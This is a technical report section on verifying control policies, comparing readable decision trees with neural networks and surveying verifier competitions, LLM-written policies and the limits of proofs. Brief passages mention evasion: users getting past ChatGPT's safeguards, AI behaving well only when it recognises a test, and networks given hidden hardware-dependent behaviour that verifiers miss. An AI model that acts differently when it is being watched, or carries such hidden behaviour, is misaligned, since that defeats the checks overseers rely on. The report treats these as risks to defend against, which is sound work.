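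## Does a policy have to be readable to be verified?

Network verifiers can now check some policies that nobody can read, so a proof does not always require a readable policy or a readable fallback. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2020, when REVEL needed a simple program beside its neural network because they could not check the network.

### Are trees faster to check?

The usual evidence that readable policies are easier to verify is a timing comparison by Bastani and colleagues. The robustness check on their 769-node Pong tree took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. They checked a neural network on the same states with Reluplex, an SMT solver built for networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's results were accurate to 0.00001 and the network's only to 0.1.

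Verifying the tree could have been faster still, because an axis-aligned tree doesn't need the linear programs that Bastani and colleagues solved. But larger trees take longer to verify, as larger networks do. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds per state, longer than the network took for its easiest state.

Kohler and colleagues object that such a comparison is not very informative, because the software for trees is very different from the software for networks. The policies were not equivalent either. The tree's teacher plays from images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the seven variables for this test.

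There are also theoretical reasons to expect a gap. According to a 2020 paper by Barceló, Monet and others, cited by Kohler and colleagues, the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. Barceló's team therefore proposed measuring a model's interpretability by how much computation such checks require.

A small example shows why networks are hard. Most of the networks in this section consist of ReLU units, which calculate a weighted sum and replace negative values with zero. Suppose the inputs are switches that are either 0 or 1. The clause "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" fails only if x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, and one unit can detect this case:

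max(0, (1 − x) + y + (1 − z) − 2)

Each unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one unit per clause outputs 0 exactly when the switch settings solve the 3-SAT puzzle, so networks are hard to check for the same reason as ensembles of trees.

Single trees avoid this problem, but they can be enormous. Suppose a machine should stop if at least 11 of its 21 sensors report a fault. A network can express this rule with one weighted sum, but an axis-aligned tree needs at least 705,432 leaves. It needs a separate "stop" leaf for each of the 352,716 possible sets of 11 faulty sensors, and a separate "run" leaf for each of the 352,716 possible sets of 11 working ones. A tree is easier to check than a network of the same size, but the network may be so much smaller here that it is easier to check overall.

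To avoid comparing different software, Kohler and colleagues ran their own test with one solver, using only linear policies and small ReLU networks. They generated 500 random queries per task, each to check whether any state in a certain box leads to an action in a certain range. An engineer might use such a query to find out whether a lander close to the ground ever pushes downwards. They report times only for queries where the answer was no, since a safety proof requires that answer. Networks that scored as more readable on their proxies took less time to check. But those proxies are computing time and size in bytes, which both grow with the network, so the test mainly shows that small networks are easier to check than large ones. It doesn't show whether trees are easier to check than networks, because it included no trees.

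Policies can also be easy to check without being readable. The lookup-table networks that Kresse and colleagues repair have one action per box, so the verifier doesn't have to estimate what they will do in each box. But the docking task had more than 300 million boxes, far too many for anyone to read. Kresse and colleagues report that such controllers can match ordinary networks even on a simulated humanoid robot.

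### How a verifier handles a network

Suppose a network decides how hard a car's steering motor works. Its input x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and it has two ReLU units:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- effort = a + b

The effort must never exceed 1.5. It equals the distance from the centre, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to derive this bound from the formulas.

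**Splitting into cases.** Each unit is either active or inactive, and an inactive unit outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network becomes one linear formula, and the verifier can settle the question with a linear program. Two units give at most four cases, but 100 units give up to about 10³⁰. Solvers like Reluplex rule out many cases at once, but Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case effort still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

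The verifier can instead propagate bounds, calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer. Here a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so the effort lies between 0 and 2. This range includes forbidden values, so the check is inconclusive. The range is too wide because it ignores that a and b can't both be large. Verifiers account for such connections by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits cancels x and shows that the effort is at most 1, which proves the constraint.

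**Branch and bound.** If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes even the simple ranges tight enough. In the right half, b is 0 and a is at most 1, and in the left half, a is 0 and b is at most 1. The verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or treat the active and inactive cases of a unit separately. The number of splits needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs and units.

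### What verifiers achieve on single decisions

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems with 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines all three techniques on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models.

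One of the benchmarks, ACAS Xu, comes from aircraft collision avoidance. It consists of 186 problems for 45 networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. A tool has six hours for the whole set, or just under two minutes per problem on average. The competition's format previously could not express constraints that apply the same network twice, such as monotonicity. The 2026 version can, and the competition added a monotonicity benchmark based on the ACAS Xu networks.

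The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. This makes verifiers seem more powerful than they are for policies, because verification problems for image classifiers typically cover only small changes to a single image. A constraint like "never accelerate within 10 m of the car ahead" covers a much larger range of inputs. Networks in the control benchmarks also tend to be much smaller. For instance, the network in a benchmark on Lyapunov functions, which must meet their conditions throughout a region, has only 275 parameters.

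### Collision avoidance and other whole runs

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools checked whole runs of systems controlled by neural networks. One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is based on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X and advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given previously, and each network has five layers of 20 units.

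In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another one and is descending. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. A tool called CORA checked four rates of descent, first for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted responses and then for one who always chooses the least helpful:

| Descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Least helpful response |
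|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | violation |
| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

No check took longer than about a fifth of a second. The "safe" results don't cover pilots who vary their responses, although the full benchmark requires covering them.

Most of the violations would occur under any policy. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other one and descends at 28.5 feet per second will be only about 93 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the benchmark allows. At 25.5 feet per second, the distance shrinks to 99.5 feet. Only the violation at 22.5 feet per second depends on the networks' advice.

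Across all the benchmarks, CORA produced 14 proofs, found 7 violations and reached no conclusion in 2 cases. One proof, which took 33 seconds, shows that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches the right height within five seconds and stays there. The network that Schilling and colleagues replaced with a tree had taken hours to verify, but that was for a different quadrotor task, so the times are not directly comparable.

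CORA also proved that a network brings a cart-pole system to rest in the middle of the track within eight seconds and keeps it there for two more, a total of 500 decisions. This proof covers the cart's position, which the proof for the five-node tree did not. However, the network can apply any force up to a limit, and the proof covers only 40% of the intended range for each start variable, or 2.6% of the volume of intended starting states.

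How a policy is trained can matter more for verification than its form. In a navigation task, CORA checked two networks, neither of them readable, each with two layers of 64 units. Verification took 412 seconds for the network with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states to make it robust, a speedup of about 180 times.

Over-approximation is still a problem for networks, too. CORA's result was inconclusive for a spacecraft that must obey a speed limit while docking, even though its position has only two coordinates and the simulated runs looked stable. The calculated set of possible states grew too large over 40 steps.

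### Checking a policy without looking inside

If the task has a limited number of states, the checker can verify the policy without analysing the network. It can run the network in every state the policy reaches, record the actions and calculate probabilities from the resulting Markov chain.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applies this to networks that a language model writes directly, without any training. The language model receives a description of the task and the constraint, and returns every weight as a number. This is possible because ReLU units can express rules exactly. For a whole-number variable such as fuel,

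max(0, fuel − 3) − max(0, fuel − 4)

is 1 if there are at least 4 units left and 0 otherwise. The language model also lists some states with the actions it intends, and a program checks whether the network chooses them. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the policy meets the constraint. If it is too low, the language model gets the result and tries again.

Gross tested two language models on three small tasks, running each model three times per task. In all 18 runs, the first accepted network achieved the best possible probability. The largest networks have two layers of 32 units, which amounts to 1,606 parameters for the taxi task, in which a taxi must pick up and drop off passengers without running out of fuel.

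A further test required that, until the taxi had completed both jobs, it never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the network met this constraint with probability 1 but chose the best action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model edited the weights to match a list of best actions, the share rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the constraint fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this. The share of best actions is a poor guide to whether the taxi meets the constraint, because it includes states the taxi never enters, and one wrong action on the taxi's route can break the constraint.

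The language model also writes notes on what the units are meant to do, which makes the network partly readable. But the network doesn't always behave as the notes describe. In one run, it chose the intended action in only 7 of the 15 listed states, so anyone who relied on the notes would have misunderstood it.

A language model can also be the policy itself. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present a tool that describes a state in words, sends the description to the language model and turns the reply into an action. The tool repeats this for every state that can follow until it finds no new ones. Storm then checks the result against the constraint. The researchers verified openly available language models in grid worlds, but these generally performed worse than policies from deep reinforcement learning.

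The verification requires a fixed random seed so that the same description always produces the same reply. The proof therefore applies only to one model with one seed and one way of describing the states. Rewording the description could change the actions, so it would require a new check.

### How far is this from today's language models?

The table compares the sizes of policies and other networks in this section.

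| Policy or network | Inputs | Size | Decisions covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree for Pong | 7 | 769 nodes | 1 | Bastani and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | about 13,000 parameters per network | 1 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million parameters | 1 | Ladner and colleagues |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | nine networks with about 1,900 parameters each | 10 | Sasaki and colleagues |
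| Quadrotor | 12 | about 9,300 parameters | 50 | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Taxi | 10 | 1,606 parameters, at most 16,496 states | unlimited | Gross |

A policy doesn't have to be readable to be verified, but either the policy must be small or the check must cover only a few states or steps. Readable policies are usually small, which explains much of their advantage in verification.

Large language models are far outside this range. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as the image classifier and 100 million times as large as the quadrotor's network. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to bound than plain layers of ReLU units. The two transformers in one of the competition's image benchmarks have only about 70,000 parameters each.

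Running the model in every state avoids the problem of its size, but the number of states can still be a problem. At one second per reply, 16,496 states take about four and a half hours, and the 100 million states of a coarsely divided cart-pole task take more than three years. When a language model works with free text, its state is everything it has read and written so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 pieces. No checker can go through them all, and nobody has a method for a model of this size that can prove results for large groups of texts at once.

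### Letting a language model write the policy

An engineer could instead have a language model write a short program and verify only that. The difficulty of the check then depends on the program, not on the model that wrote it. For the taxi, the program might be:

```
if fuel <= distance_to_station + 1:  drive to the station
else if passenger on board:          drive to the destination
else:                                drive to the passenger
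```

One cell from the station, this taxi doesn't refuel until it has 2 units of fuel left, so it might carry a passenger with only 3 units. If the taxi can reach that state, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the language model can raise the limit and try again. Gross uses the same loop for weights.

Reading a program can also show what its behaviour depends on, which a proof alone doesn't. Gross took six networks that always completed two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four always succeeded and two never did, a difference the two-job check could not have revealed. A reader can see that the program above doesn't use the number of completed jobs, so it can't change its behaviour just because it has completed two. The engineer would still have to repeat the check for three jobs, because the taxi might start the third with less fuel.

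Gross mentions earlier work in which language models wrote policies as code, but his own experiments cover only networks, so they don't show which approach succeeds more often. The engineer should also restrict the programming language, for example by banning loops without a fixed limit, since no algorithm can verify every program. Writing a policy as code helps only if a short program can do the job. Such a program may be enough for a taxi on a grid, but it can't replace a language model that answers customers' letters.

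## What can a correct proof still leave open?

Suppose a checker proves that the taxi program from the previous section never runs out of fuel. The real taxi can still run out because its fuel gauge sticks, because roadworks make a trip longer than any in the model, or because someone installed an older version of the program. The proof also covers only fuel, so the taxi can still run a red light.

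### Constraints that nobody wrote

Kohler and colleagues timed their solver on random queries because designing queries that cover all risks "is an open problem". Random queries are good enough for measuring speed, but a random box of states paired with a random range of actions rarely describes a real danger. An auditor of a lunar lander may think to forbid a downward push near the ground but not a sideways drift out of the landing area.

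The proof for the five-node cart-pole tree has a gap of this kind, because it covers the pole but not the cart's position.

A broader constraint would leave fewer gaps. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider requiring that a system never take an action that may plausibly harm a person. To check this, a verifier would need formal definitions of "harm" and "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They also suggest checking a system against several specifications at once, though this would still miss anything that all the specifications omit.

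### Errors in the model of the environment

A model can be too coarse even if all its numbers are right. Schilling and colleagues sketch a quadrotor that is inside its safety corridor at every moment a discrete-time check examines, but briefly leaves it in between. The example is hypothetical, since the tree they tested keeps the quadrotor inside the corridor. They note, however, that their earlier method for building shields detects violations only at the discrete moments.

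Suppose the corridor's upper limit is 1 m and the check tests the drone's height every 0.2 seconds. The drone is at 0.98 m, rising at 1 m/s, while its policy accelerates it downwards at 10 m/s². After 0.1 seconds it is at 1.03 m, outside the corridor. After 0.2 seconds it is back at 0.98 m, so the check does not detect the violation.

An error bound can close this gap. If the vertical acceleration never exceeds 10 m/s² in either direction, the height differs from a straight line between two checked values by at most 10 · 0.2² / 8 = 0.05 m. So proving that the drone is at or below 0.95 m at every check also proves that it never rises above 1 m.

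The same idea works when the numbers in the model are slightly wrong. With a threshold of 0.6, the water tank's level is between 0.1 and 0.9 after every hour, so the proof that it stays between 0 and 1 still holds if each hour's change differs from the model's prediction by up to 0.1.

Establishing such a bound is hard when a program has learned the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, cites research in which programs learned models with a measurable abstraction error, the gap between the simplified model and the original. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. A model could have a small average error because it predicts the tank's next level exactly in 999 hours out of 1,000, but the tank may still overflow if the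 pump sticks in the remaining hour and adds 0.6.

An engineer can also monitor the proof's assumptions while the system runs. For the tank, a monitor would compare each new level with the prediction and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.1. If the pump adds 0.45 instead of 0.3, a level of 0.3 rises to 0.75, and someone still has time to switch the pump off. If the level was 0.6, the tank has already overflowed when the alarm sounds. Monitoring therefore works best where the proof leaves a wide margin. Marzari and colleagues list one run-time monitoring method in their survey, and it gives a probabilistic guarantee.

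A system can also make a model wrong by changing the behavior the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. They use it to argue that test results can become outdated, but so would a proof that relies on a model of human drivers.

### Errors in what the policy sees

The toy Pong proof assumes that the policy receives the ball's exact coordinates. A system that views the screen through a camera must first calculate them from pixels, and the proof does not cover that step. If the vision software places the ball three units too far to the left, the paddle may miss it even though the proof is correct.

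The usual remedy is to include measurement errors in the check. In the car example, the tree with a threshold of 10 m never accelerates when the measured distance is 10 m or less. If the sensor can be off by 0.5 m, a car that is really 9.8 m away may be measured at 10.3 m, and the tree accelerates. Raising the threshold to 10.5 m makes the constraint hold for the true distance. The regions of noisy readings that Marzari and colleagues describe serve the same purpose.

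A safety margin works only if the sensor error has a known limit. In fog, a camera may miss the car ahead entirely, and no sensible margin covers that. A second sensor can help. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, two redundant components that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n², provided their failures are independent.

That condition is easy to violate. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one car in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same car once in a million cases. But suppose they fail only in fog, which is present 1% of the time, and each then independently misses one car in ten. Each sensor still misses one car in a thousand overall, but both now miss the same car once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often. A monitor that brakes when the sensors disagree wouldn't catch these failures, because both sensors report an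 empty road.

### Errors in the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217. A verifier that ignores rounding errors can return "safe" when the constraint doesn't hold.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating point error could undermine the verdicts of MIPVerify, a verifier that is sound and complete in theory. They used 32 images from each of two data sets and five ways of running the network, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a slightly changed image that the network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The result shows that someone who can choose the inputs can break the verifier's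 guarantee. It doesn't show how often ordinary verdicts are wrong, because they had adjusted the brightness of the original images until the verifier only just accepted them.

Axis-aligned trees are less exposed to this problem because their tests only compare stored numbers, which requires no rounding. Rounding can affect oblique tests, which add up products, and checks over a whole run, which have to calculate the system's motion.

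Jia and Rinard warn that verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999 does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, which can be much larger than this margin in some networks. A sounder method is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always stays between them.

Another safeguard is a **proof certificate**, a record of the proof that a second program can check. For the tank, the certificate could be the interval from 0 to 1, and the second program only needs to confirm that this is an inductive invariant. It doesn't matter how the first program found the interval, or whether that program has bugs. The second program can be short, which makes it easier to inspect or even verify.

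A certificate lets a second program catch mistakes made by the program that searched for the proof. It doesn't help if both programs rely on the same false assumption, for example about how the deployed policy calculates.

### Differences between the verified and the deployed version

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a robustness checker that other researchers had formally verified. The checker calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but the networks it checks run in floating point, which rounds its results. For all three networks tested, Murray found inputs for which the checker's guarantee was false.

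For networks with ordinary training, this hardly matters in practice. The false guarantees concerned changes of 0.00000004 to 0.000002, while the standard limits for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard limits, Murray's search found no false guarantee for any test image. When Murray deliberately altered the weights, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but up to 7.9% of the guarantees were demonstrably false. A checker that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish such a network from a harmless one.

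The order of a calculation also affects its result. In single precision, 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1, although the same three numbers gave 0 above. Computers that perform many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that an attacker can give a network hidden behaviour that appears only on certain hardware or software, and that every verifier tested missed it. An auditor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier therefore has to consider the hardware and software it will run on.

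Murray's own method adds a limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs. It rejects every guarantee that the earlier search refuted, and still takes only milliseconds per input. Murray checked the underlying theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Nobody has verified the separate Python program that applies the theory, so a smaller gap of the same kind remains. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's calculations to multiples of a fixed step, which can remove rounding errors completely.

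Most differences have more ordinary causes, such as retraining, pruning or a new sensor. Someone has to repeat the check after each such change. This is faster with a policy like the quadrotor tree, which took at most six and a half minutes to verify, than with the network it imitates, which took hours. Engineers can also detect changes made to the policy since the proof by comparing a digital fingerprint of the verified file with that of the file on the machine.

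### Can proofs make advanced AI safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of verification to the most capable AI systems. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

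The cart-pole proofs have the same structure on a tiny scale. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation, so it doesn't have to be absolute. Developers would have to provide it above certain levels of risk.

Their main argument is that tests can't rule out failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good support for theory but weaker support for proofs, because bridge builders rely on approximate models with generous safety margins.

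Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a verifier would need more accurate measurements of the initial state than can be obtained in practice. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Other commenters disputed this, using the example of freezing water. One argued that even someone who knew the fundamental theory perfectly couldn't predict the details of freezing without having observed it. This objection matters more for verification than whether the fundamental laws are complete, because a verifier needs a model it can calculate with, and such models are approximations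 whose errors people have to measure.

Omohundro also argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This answers the objection that no algorithm can verify every program, and the policies in this report support the argument. But another commenter pointed out that designing for verifiability doesn't solve the problem of specification. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet would require a description of every system the program might affect.

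When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower aim: protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. The constraints for this aim are much easier to write down. Even an untrusted AI could design such systems, as long as it supplied proofs that a trusted program could check. A commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

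In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. He thinks that restricting AI to this purpose would be uncompetitive, and that some proposals require proofs about biology that are far beyond current science.

Max Tegmark, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, is more optimistic. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a program that analysed a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same task. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the code, so it only helps someone who runs the code instead of the network. Tegmark also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as selling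 drugs without them is illegal. But the bounds for drugs come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports measuring risks more than proving theorems.

Events since 2024 have supported one part of the optimists' case. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a person with a PhD by 2026, and argued that this would make verified systems cheap. Murray developed the Rocq proofs in the 2026 paper with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. People still have to check whether a theorem states the right property, but they can spend their time on that if AI can write the proofs.

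The hardest part of the proposal is the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate what could happen. For a cart and a pole, a cautious model is still precise enough to be useful. But if the model had to allow for every drug reaction nobody can rule out, the verifier would reject almost any new drug. Improving the verifier wouldn't solve this, because a less cautious model would require biological knowledge that doesn't exist yet.
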